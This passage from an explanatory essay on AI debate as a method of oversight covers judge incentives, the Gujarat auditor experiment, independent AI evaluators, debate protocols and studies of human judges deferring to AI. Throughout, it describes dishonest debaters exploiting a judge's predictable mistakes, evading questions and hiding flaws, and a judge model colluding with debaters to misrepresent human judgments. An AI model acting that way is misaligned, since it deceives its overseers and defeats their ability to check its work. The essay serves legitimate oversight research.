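In an invented example, half the judges are biased, each party finds proof 60% of the time, and $V = 3$, $R = 5$, $U = 10$ and $H = 2$. When neither party has produced proof, a biased judge makes the wrong decision a third of the time, and a loser who found nothing appeals about 63% of the time. If an appeal costs 5, nobody appeals and the side a biased judge favors always wins.

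Appeals work here because the parties hide evidence. If a neutral investigator had already reported everything, an appeal would uncover nothing new, and the judge could ignore the threat of one. Iossa and Palumbo show that, as long as appeals are cheap enough, punishing the parties for hiding evidence is never worthwhile.

The judge in their model knows the truth without any effort, so the model covers bias but not idleness. The threat of reversal could also make a judge read more carefully, as long as careless verdicts are the ones that get reversed. Debate has an advantage here because every wrong verdict has a loser who was right and can point to what the judge missed. In consultancy, nobody complains when the judge accepts a false answer, just as few of Prendergast's clients report a benefit they shouldn't have received.

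A debater trained to win will appeal every loss unless failed appeals are penalized. The judge who hears the appeal also has to see more than the first judge did. If both make the same systematic error, the second will uphold it, and a first judge rewarded for avoiding reversals will learn to make that error more often.

### Scoring judges against each other

Peer prediction scores a judge by how well the judge's reports predict those of other judges, so it doesn't require knowing the true answer. The theory is that people who examine the same thing separately will notice related things.

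The simplest scheme pays two judges whenever they agree, so they can earn the payment every time by accepting everything. A common correction subtracts the rate at which their verdicts match on different questions, such as when one judges question 5 and the other question 12. Two judges who always accept match just as often on different questions as on the same one, so they score zero.

This correction doesn't catch a shared shortcut. Suppose that A is right half the time, a judge who checks is right 90% of the time, and the more fluent debater is right 70% of the time:

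| How the two judges decide | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always accept | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both check | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Both pick the more fluent debater | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| One checks, the other goes by fluency | 66% | 50% | 0.16 |

Two judges who go by fluency score higher than two who check, even though they put in less effort and make more mistakes. If one judge starts checking while its partner still goes by fluency, the checking judge's score falls from 0.50 to 0.16. The employer can reduce the risk that both go by fluency by pairing judges who are unlikely to share a shortcut, for example by giving one of them the debate rewritten in uniform prose. Scoring some cases against known answers would also help, but the employer would then need known answers again.

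Researchers have begun to apply the idea to language models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports an experiment in which three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, answered questions in 85 domains. A smaller model, Mistral-7B, acted as the expert. Larger models got higher peer prediction scores, and domains with higher scores tended to have more accurate answers. This is encouraging for weak supervision, because the method ranked strong models correctly without a strong supervisor. However, the researchers also assessed the models' reasoning, using size as a stand-in for its quality. The ranking also doesn't show what would happen if the models shared a false belief, which seems quite likely for models trained on similar text.

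*LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes a related method in which each model ranks every model's answers to a question, including its own, with the names removed and the order shuffled. This makes it harder for a model to favour its own answers, though it might still recognise its own style. The method measures only which answers the models prefer, so answers with a flaw that all the models favour will rank well.

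### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

There is good evidence from outside AI that changing who hires and pays a checker changes what the checker reports. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in western India, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit from an outside firm. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Besides being biased, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

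The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to run an experiment on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the economists picked the auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

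Under the old system, 29% of audits reported a reading as within the legal limit when the recheck showed that it wasn't. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. In the plants that kept the old system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit (75% to 100% of it), compared with 19% of the rechecks.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and under the new one the same firm was less likely to report that a plant complied. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. The result also counts against a suggestion from psychologists, which Duflo and colleagues cite, that auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests can't be impartial.

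The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. With 473 plants they could not have tested each separately, and they expected some of the parts to fail alone. For example, if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with rechecks. When accuracy pay started a year later, reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, after falling through the first year. This suggests paying for accuracy helped, but the evidence is weaker because nobody randomised the timing.

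The result is encouraging for debate judges because one set of reforms made the same auditors both more careful and less partial. The researchers removed the auditors' reason to please the plant and gave them a separate reason to take the measurements. The result doesn't show that impartial pay would have been enough by itself, because rechecks were in place from the start.

The rechecks also depended on the truth being unusually easy to check, since a second team could visit the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. In their longer report, Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at roughly $400 per plant per year for proper audits and $180 for rechecks. They also warn against making rechecks very rare and penalties very large, which seems cheaper, because rarer rechecks are easier to corrupt and make a bribe worth more.

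### Who hires the evaluators of AI companies?

AI developers choose their outside evaluators much as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of several large AI companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic had already said it would pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. In the same announcement, Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

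Under several proposals, the state would set safety goals and license private verifiers to certify developers that meet them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, and Connecticut has passed a law setting up a pilot with up to five. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* opposes the usual form of these plans because the developer would select and pay the verifier.

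According to AI Frontiers, supporters of licensing think private verifiers understand the technology better than any agency could, and that competition will raise their standards. But verifiers compete for the business of whoever hires them. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms competed in the first year of the experiment, and plants used that competition to buy cheap, favourable reports. If developers hire the verifiers, competition will raise standards only if the licensing body catches and removes lenient ones.

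The better argument for letting developers choose is that AI evaluators are not interchangeable. The engineering firms in Gujarat all took the same readings, so a lottery could assign any of them to any plant. But the groups that OpenAI signed up in November 2026 do different work. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, Goodfire analyses the internals of models, and the nonprofit METR examines misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A lottery could easily send the wrong specialist. Central payment doesn't have this problem, and a public body could match evaluators to jobs without giving the developer the final say.

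People who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that Anthropic and OpenAI worried evaluators might carry proprietary information to rivals, and that the companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The concern about leaks is reasonable, but outsiders may need the same information to judge a model's risk.

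Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a partial answer, which is that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR now has access similar to an employee's. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Newer evaluators get less information and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, works on those terms, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access after SecureBio finishes reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report. Trying out a new partner before trusting it with secrets is sensible, but it also lets the company under review decide whether its reviewer gets more access. That gives the reviewer a reason to be agreeable even if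 it owns no shares.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has similar protections. Apollo says OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A ban on evaluators owning shares in the developer would not cover an evaluator that hopes the developer will buy it.

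Evaluators also depend on the developer's staff, who will tell them less if they fear for their jobs. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of three employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

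These terms all aim to keep evaluators independent, but they do less to reward care. The Gujarat model is hard to copy here because there is no agreed way to recheck an evaluation. A researcher at Redwood Research told NPR how difficult it is to make sure that test results are informative about a model outside the test setting. Two competent teams might disagree about the same model, so paying one for matching the other could reward conformity, as in peer prediction. A developer could instead score evaluators' forecasts of how a model will behave after release. But serious failures are rare, and a good warning may lead the developer to fix the fault, which makes the forecast look wrong.

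AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing a developer's risks has its own money at stake. This comes closest to a scoring rule, because the insurer must pay claims if it misses a danger and loses customers to cheaper rivals if it exaggerates one. It works less well for disasters whose damages exceed the insurer's assets, because the insurer can't lose more than it has.

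Accurate findings also have to matter to the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if they don't affect decisions about development. In a separate part of the Gujarat experiment, for example, the regulator increased its own inspections of some plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. The inspectors reported more violations, but costly penalties hardly increased, and in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly.

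## Should the judge ask questions, apply fixed rules or rule by belief?

A judge with a good reason to make an effort still has to know how to use that effort. The most natural approach is to hear both debaters and vote for whoever seems to be right. The judge could also follow fixed rules, as in a school debating competition, where a claim that nobody answers counts as established. Or the judge could question the debaters.

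Voting for the side one believes is probably the only honest option for someone who just wants an answer. In training, though, the verdict is also a reward, and the debaters learn whatever wins it, so a judge can reach the right verdict without teaching them anything about arguing honestly.

### Ten additions in place of 1,023

Suppose a debater states the total of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can add two numbers but has no time to add up the whole list. The debater gives a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to the original claim. The opponent then picks the half it thinks is wrong, and the debater splits that half in the same way. After ten splits, one number remains, and the judge looks it up in the list. The judge has done ten additions instead of 1,023.

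If the original total is false, either the two half-totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is false. A liar can make the figures add up by giving a false half-total at each split, but eventually has to give two figures that don't add up or a number that isn't in the list. An opponent who can add up the whole list always knows which half to pick.

The judge has few checks to make, but must make them. If the judge skips each check at random with probability $s$, a lie escapes with probability $s$, because the liar needs only one bad step to go unchecked. A judge who skips a tenth of the checks at random completes all ten additions in only 35% of debates, but still catches 90% of lies. Skipping the same check every time is much worse. If the judge is always tired by the end and never looks up the last number, the liar can put the falsehood there and win every debate.

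Predictable mistakes are just as dangerous. The judge does only ten additions, but the liar chooses which ten, since the opponent has to follow the false claim into whichever half the liar puts it in. Suppose the judge reliably gets one kind of addition wrong, and one addition in 200 is of that kind. The chance that the judge would get at least one of the 1,023 possible additions wrong is then 99%. A liar who knows the judge's weakness can steer the debate to such an addition and state the wrong total that the judge will reach. If the judge made mistakes equally often but at random, the liar would win at most one debate in 200.

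### Voting for the side the judge believes

In 2020 Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar addition problem to argue that a judge who votes by belief trains debaters badly. The splitting procedure works only if the judge lets the last disputed step decide the whole debate. A judge who votes by belief hasn't committed to that, and Demski thought this would cause problems both early and late in training.

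Early on, both debaters make many mistakes. The judge sees unreliable half-totals from both debaters and a few additions that check out, which isn't enough to establish the total of the whole list. Catching one debater in a false half-total doesn't help much either, because the other debater's answer may well be wrong too. So a debater who splits the sum honestly gets little reward for it and has no reason to keep doing it.

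Late in training, the judge trusts the first debater too much. As Demski understood the scheme, one debater answers first and the other has to give a different answer. A skilled first debater will choose the true answer, which usually leaves the second defending a false one. A judge who knows this will believe the first debater almost whatever happens, and may excuse a false statement from it because the statement might not affect the answer.

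Demski illustrated this with a mock debate. The first debater says the total is 92 and gives no reasons. The second says it is 91, made up of 50 and 41, and demands a similar breakdown. The first refuses, pointing out that the judge already trusts it and that details would only give its opponent something to attack, and it wins the debate.

As the earlier model of checking predicted, this judge doesn't check because a reliable AI makes an unexamined verdict safe. But the first debater then loses nothing by being wrong. Without the reward that made it honest, further training could make it less honest again. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might avoid both problems, but he hadn't seen an argument that one would.

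The early problem looks easier to solve. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that the systems could first learn from records of human debates, so they wouldn't depend on the judge's verdicts to learn what a good argument looks like. Debaters built from language models also know a lot about arguing before this training starts. The late problem is more serious because it gets worse as training succeeds.

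### Rules about what wins

Demski considered two ways to limit the judge's discretion. One is the school debating rule, under which a claim stands unless the opponent refutes it, and a refutation stands unless someone refutes that. This gives debaters a reason to answer each other, but whoever speaks last can make false claims that no one can refute. In the addition example, a liar would announce a false half-total on the final turn.

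The other rule is that the first debater to say something the judge can recognise as false loses. If neither does, the judge votes by belief. Demski took the idea from the holiday debate in the 2018 paper, where Alice would lose if she responded to Bob's case for Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii. The rule penalises detail as well as lying. A debater who says only "92" makes one claim, which the judge can't check, but adding two half-totals brings the number of claims to three, and the debater can lose on any of them.

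Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that the weight of an unanswered claim should depend on how much time the opponent had left to challenge it. If there was none, the judge uses their own best guess. If there was time for $N$ more rounds and nobody objected, the judge assumes that the debater could have defended the claim for $N$ rounds. A debater then gains nothing by stating a false half-total on the final turn. Saying "92" and refusing to explain doesn't work either, because a debater whose reasons go unchallenged beats one who gave none.

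When a debater does object, the verdict no longer depends on the rest of the argument. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the rules they were testing at OpenAI at the end of 2019. Each debater makes an argument of two to four short claims, then raises objections to the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or fight it. If they fight it, the next round is entirely about that objection, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. The judge may need the earlier rounds to understand the final claims, but rules on those claims alone.

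They adopted this structure because free-form debates kept failing, even with able judges who spent about an hour on each. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Dishonest debaters avoided the weak parts of their arguments. When one was asked what would happen if the ice varied in density, the debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. The judge then had trouble keeping track of which objections the debaters had answered.

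When debaters had to commit to specific claims, another trick emerged. They worded a claim vaguely and decided later what it had meant. To stop this, Barnes and colleagues let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, which couldn't know how the argument had since developed. If the answers conflicted, the debater could quote them to the judge. The questioning happened outside the main debate, so it took none of the judge's time. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate.

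Christiano didn't claim to know exactly how much an unanswered claim is worth, which he called the open research question. He agreed that the judge's assumption would be false early in training. He also thought the conflict between rules and belief would fade if debate worked, because a judge who knows that the better answer reliably wins can follow the rules and believe the verdict. But this depends on training having succeeded, so it can't be used to show that training will succeed.

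The rules do seem to give debaters better incentives than belief alone, if the debaters are skilled. If they are unskilled, a strict rule may make the wrong side win because the other side made an honest mistake. Michael and colleagues dropped the 2018 paper's rule against exposed lies for this reason and told their judges to state what they believed. The judges still usually turned strongly against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Sometimes this led them to the wrong answer, because the honest debater had misread the story or the liar had convinced the judge that the honest debater was lying. Michael and colleagues expect punishing exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve, as Christiano's argument also implies.

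In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) suggested that the judge accept arguments only from debaters who are clearly acting in good faith under agreed rules, which their opponents would help enforce. This would discourage manipulation, but someone still has to decide what good faith means, and a debater can accuse an honest opponent of breaking the rules.

### Hiding who answered first

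Demski's late-training problem depends on the judge knowing which debater chose its answer first. If both debaters answer at the same time, neither chooses first, but two copies of the same system will often give the same answer. Christiano suggested discarding those cases and drawing new answers. Demski objected that the debaters then learn nothing from questions they agree on, and that their agreement doesn't show the answer is right.

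The alternative is to let one debater answer first and hide from the judge which one it was. The debaters may still reveal this. One could argue that its opponent's answer seems chosen to stay close to its own, and might even prove it if it could inspect its opponent's internal workings. Kosoy proposed having one pair of systems supply the answers and a second pair argue for them. The second pair wouldn't be told which system was proposing an answer and which was trying to undermine it, so they couldn't reveal it to the judge.

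Assigning sides at random is simpler. If the question has two possible answers and each debater is randomly assigned one to defend, a debater's position gives the judge no information about the truth. Demski said this greatly reduced his concern. Random assignment also keeps the odds near even, where a neutral judge has the most to gain from checking.

Assigning sides doesn't suit the many interesting questions that lack two neat answers. The truth may be that it depends, or that both options are wrong, and debaters held to two options will spend their time arguing about what the question means. Assigning sides also doesn't prevent the judge's existing beliefs about the question from affecting the decision. When the answers aren't fixed in advance, Kosoy noted, a judge who keeps seeing good ones may get used to awarding high scores and stop examining the arguments, even if nothing reveals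 who went first.

### What later protocols leave to the judge

The addition example assumes a very capable opponent, one that can add up 1,024 numbers and so always knows which half is false. If it couldn't, and the liar had hidden a single false number, the opponent would have to guess at each split and would reach that number in only one of every 1,024 debates on average.

In what researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it. If the rules let an unrefuted argument stand, the dishonest debater wins. A more attentive judge wouldn't help, because the debate never reaches the faulty step.

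Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem for arguments that a person could check in full, given enough time. One debater writes out every step. The other points to a single step it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that. For a long legal contract, a person might read one disputed passage and whatever it depends on. However long the argument, the number of human judgments stays the same, and the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem alone. (This is what makes the scheme doubly efficient. Earlier proofs allowed the honest debater unlimited computation.)

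They also cover steps on which people disagree. In their example, an AI reviewing studies of caffeine and learning leaves one out because its methods are flawed, and says three-quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the researchers ask a sample of people. The first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three-quarters.

That handles disagreement well, but it rewards the debater for predicting people's opinions. If most people would wrongly call the study flawed, the debater is rewarded for saying so too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when human judgment is wrong on some set of questions.

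The number of people to ask depends on how sensitive the result is to small shifts in opinion. An average barely changes if a few people answer differently, whereas the answer to "did an odd number of people say yes?" changes if just one person does. If $K$ measures this sensitivity, the number of judgments grows with $K^2$ and not with the length of the argument. The published protocol is still far from practical, because at $K = 1$ its constants require about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, though a proof like this only needs the number to be fixed.

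Prover-estimator debate (2025) addresses arguments whose flaws neither side can find. As UK AISI describes it, the prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. The method depends on the argument being stable, meaning that small changes in those probabilities don't change the conclusion. It gives no answer to questions that lack a stable argument, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

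Here too, the human judges only the final claim in a line of argument. A prover could use the same word in different senses in different parts of the argument, so that every part looks true but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only the final claim will miss the switch. Questioning separate copies of the debater might reveal it, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include that step.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) sets out a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers in a field support some assumption, and names 66 that she says do. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least 17 of the 66. Even if her opponent, Bob, doesn't know which ones she misreported, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random.

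If Alice had said that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report would overturn the majority, and Bob would have only a one in 50 chance of finding it. Under the protocol, Bob can show that the conclusion depends too heavily on single pieces of evidence, and Alice then loses. This rule seems reasonable for arguments that rely on fuzzy human judgment at every step.

To generalise this, Li and colleagues give each smaller claim $i$ a weight $t_i \ge 0$. Any set of claims $B$ that would reverse the conclusion if Alice were wrong about all of them must have a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

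$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

Bob picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight, so if the conclusion is false, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false claim. Alice then breaks that claim down further. After $d$ rounds, the judge rules on the one remaining claim and detects a lie with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

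With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, the chance that a run catches a lie is one in 64. About 190 runs, each taking one judgment, would catch a lie 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 parts, checking everything at the bottom would take 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can ask for human judgments but can't examine how people reach them. They also show that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker, because the estimator's winning strategy may depend on how the prover lies.

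This protocol does not help with the addition example, where long sums still need an opponent who can add. One wrong half-total makes the whole total wrong, so $\rho$ is 2 at each split. Over ten splits, the guarantee falls to one in 1,024, the same as for an opponent who guesses.

The small chance of catching a lie also makes the judge's random errors matter more. Suppose the judge gets 1% of the final claims wrong. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, an honest Alice wins 99% of runs and a dishonest one may win 97.5%. Honesty still wins more often, but training would need many runs to detect the difference. A single loss no longer proves that Alice lied, since an honest Alice would lose at least one run in 190 about 85% of the time.

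### The assumption of good human input

The protocols can reduce the judge's work to a single judgment about the final claim, but all these theorems assume that judgment is correct. If people reliably accept some false claim, it counts as true in the mathematics.

UK AISI makes this an explicit condition in its version of the 2025 safety case sketch. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, in this case AI research inside the company that built it. The sketch's argument depends on human judgments rewarding correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debaters actually put to the judge.

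People can't judge every debate in training, so a model has to imitate them. The human judgments must not be systematically wrong too often, and the model must not systematically misrepresent them. The model might misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. UK AISI hopes to rule out deliberate misrepresentation by showing that the judge model isn't capable of it. That is plausible for a weak judge, but harder to show for one strong enough to follow difficult arguments.

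Trial debates could provide evidence about the human part. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's judgments with known answers, although good judgment there may not carry over to other subjects. Without known answers, researchers can look for familiar biases but may miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody knows yet how low the rate of systematic error has to be, and UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

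To limit the problem, the sketch covers only research questions and excludes value judgments, on which people would probably be more biased. UK AISI also suggests letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. This could help an honest debater avoid a trap, but a dishonest debater could exploit it too, so the rules would need a way to tell honest uses from dishonest ones.

### Umpires and inquisitors

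In these protocols the judge waits for a dispute and then rules on it. Courts in common-law countries such as the United States and Britain work in roughly the same way, with each side's lawyer looking for evidence and arguing as hard as the rules allow. In the inquisitorial tradition, a neutral magistrate runs the investigation, develops the evidence and presents it.

Michael and colleagues list the usual complaints about leaving the work to opposing lawyers. The more skilled or better-funded side has an advantage. Lawyers withhold evidence to surprise the other side, and they distort testimony. Trials become so long and expensive that defendants accept plea bargains instead. Two copies of the same AI model would at least be equally skilled, and long debates between them would cost much less than long trials. Distortion is harder to remove. Debate experiments are meant to find out whether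 a judge who hears two slanted accounts reaches the truth.

An inquisitor would avoid the slant, but someone would have to ensure that the inquisitor wanted the truth. Michael and colleagues point out that if developers could train an AI to seek the truth reliably, they would already have solved the problem that debate is meant to solve. A human inquisitor faces the difficulty that Dewatripont and Tirole described, since a neutral person whose pay depends on the decision may have too little reason to investigate both sides.

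A judge who questions partisan debaters falls between the two. The debaters still do the searching, but the judge can direct them to what remains unclear, which should help the judge understand the dispute. The debaters also learn from the questions what the judge doubts, and so which arguments are worth making and which the judge has already accepted.

### What happened when judges asked questions

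Two experiments from 2023 and 2024 let judges question debaters about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't read. The AI systems involved are now several generations old.

In the first, Michael and colleagues had 19 people, twelve of them undergraduates from New York University's debate team, act as both debaters and judges. Between rounds, the judge could write up to 750 characters to ask questions or say what a debater still had to prove. The debaters could also see the judge's current probabilities. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When GPT-4 did it, the figures were 78% and 80%, too close to tell apart.

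Every judge could ask questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking improved the verdicts. It does show how little questions can achieve without an opponent. In consultancy, the judge's questions were the only check on what the consultant chose to reveal, and in 52% of the wrong verdicts the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning worked in some cases, but dishonest human consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time.

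The judges in consultancy were also too confident. The scoring rule deducted a little for each extra round and a lot for confident mistakes. On average, judges would have scored better by answering "50%" at the start and asking no questions.

Khan and colleagues directly tested the effect of letting judges ask questions. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and another model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after training and a test. In some debates the judge read a finished transcript of three rounds, and in others the judge could comment or ask questions after each round.

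The human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could ask questions. They were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. This surprised Khan and colleagues, who expected judges to use their questions to direct the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. The test set had only 47 questions, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but it showed no sign of a large one.

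In a larger test, with debates on 400 questions, several AI models judged transcripts in which GPT-4-Turbo had questioned the debaters. Each model was less accurate than when it judged debates without this questioning. Most of these models had not asked the questions themselves, which weakens the result as evidence against letting judges ask questions.

One likely explanation is that the debaters couldn't make good use of the questions. When human judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were wrong, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by quoting the wrong passages. Judges in Michael and colleagues' sessions with GPT-4 often complained that they couldn't get it to produce new quotations. A judge can ask the right question and still learn nothing if the debater doesn't know which part of the story answers it.

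In a debate, the opponent already does much of the questioning. In Khan and colleagues' tests with AI judges, longer consultancies, which have no opponent, included more questions from the judge and led to better verdicts, and consultants arguing for wrong answers became less persuasive. Longer debates didn't help, and weaker judges got worse after two rounds. A judge's questions may therefore partly substitute for an opponent, although longer consultancies also gave judges more evidence to read.

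Stronger debaters would probably answer questions better, so these results may understate how much questioning can help now. They would also learn more about the judge from the questions. In Michael and colleagues' setup, a debater could watch the judge's probabilities change after each argument. This helps an honest debater clear up misunderstandings, but it also shows a dishonest one which false claims are persuading the judge.

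Some judges in Michael and colleagues' debates ended them too early, so the researchers suggest a more modest rule that would make a judge wait one more round after the first round and after any change of sides. Judges could still vote for the side they believe, but only after the other debater has had a chance to reply. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds partly to prevent judges from stopping early.

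## Do human judges check an AI's answer or defer to it?

Even if a good protocol leaves the judge only one claim to check, the judge may not check it. Research on older kinds of automation gives some reason to worry about this. People can show automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias, the more general habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, can add to the problem, because a judge who trusts the AI starts out believing its answer and may then look mainly for support.

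Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether human judges check an AI's answer or defer to it. They used open consultancy, where deferring works quite well, as it usually does outside the laboratory.

### Four questions and a chatbot

For their first study, Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, stating a probability, and then questioned GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model from OpenAI. They knew the model was right most of the time. The researchers had tested the questions on the model beforehand and chosen them so that it answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

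Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after talking to the model. The model was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by accepting all its answers.

The participants did do some checking. Each had one question on which the model was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they caught about 38% of the model's mistakes and rejected about 18% of its correct answers. Their checking left them less accurate than if they had accepted every answer, but it would still have rewarded a model in training somewhat for being right.

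Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to see how participants had reached the right answer. In 20 of them, the model argued for the right answer this time. In 40, the participant drew contradictions out of the model, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. The other 12 included four people who seem to have picked the opposite of what they meant. Looking for contradictions is real checking, but it only works on a model that contradicts itself. A more capable system could give a wrong answer without contradicting itself, and a deceptive one would try to do so.

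Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer, in a setup similar to a one-round debate. Their belief in the model's original answer rose less, by 1.07 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), compared with 1.60 for the others. Someone starting at 50% would end at 74% after reading the arguments and at 83% without them.

Seeing both arguments also made people more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was 73% against 69%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and their Brier scores were about 14% worse. The scores were probably worse because the arguments reduced people's confidence in the model, and that confidence helped on three questions out of four. This might still be a good result for an overseer, because a judge's purpose is to catch the model's mistakes. However, the researchers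 hadn't planned the analysis that found this benefit, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

### A bonus for questioning technique

Recchia and colleagues also told half the participants about a possible £6 bonus. Knowing about it had no significant effect on accuracy or on how far people followed the model. The bonus didn't reward right answers, so this result doesn't show whether paying judges for accuracy would make them more careful.

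After the experiment, the researchers showed GPT-3.5 one of the participant's conversations and told it to imitate the person's strategy on new questions. They did this for 72 questions on which the model alone scored 75%. The participant earned a £6 bonus if the imitation raised that score by at least ten percentage points, regardless of how many of their own four questions they had answered correctly. Nobody earned the bonus, although one participant's unusually long conversations brought the model to 84.9%.

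Judges had no obvious way to earn the money by checking harder, so the result is weak evidence about scoring rules, which pay judges for their own accuracy. The second study unintentionally came closer to testing that kind of payment.

### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study, judges had much more time and could check claims independently. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read a written answer by GPT-4 (again right 75% of the time), and stated a new probability. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using chatbots, and gave a final probability. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

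On average, participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value, but it failed at its main purpose of exposing mistakes.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the paper, quotes participants explaining their decisions. Several found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One who struggled to understand a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

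Some of this is sound reasoning. Suppose a search would expose a wrong answer one time in five and would never count against a right one. A judge who starts at 75% confidence and finds nothing should go up to 79%. But the judge's average confidence across all the wrong answers would fall to 63%, because it would drop to zero on a fifth of them and rise to 79% on the rest. The participants' average went up, so they seem to have given too much weight to whatever supported the AI. Another possible explanation is that a quick web search misleads people on the same questions that fool GPT-4, and the study can't fully separate the two.

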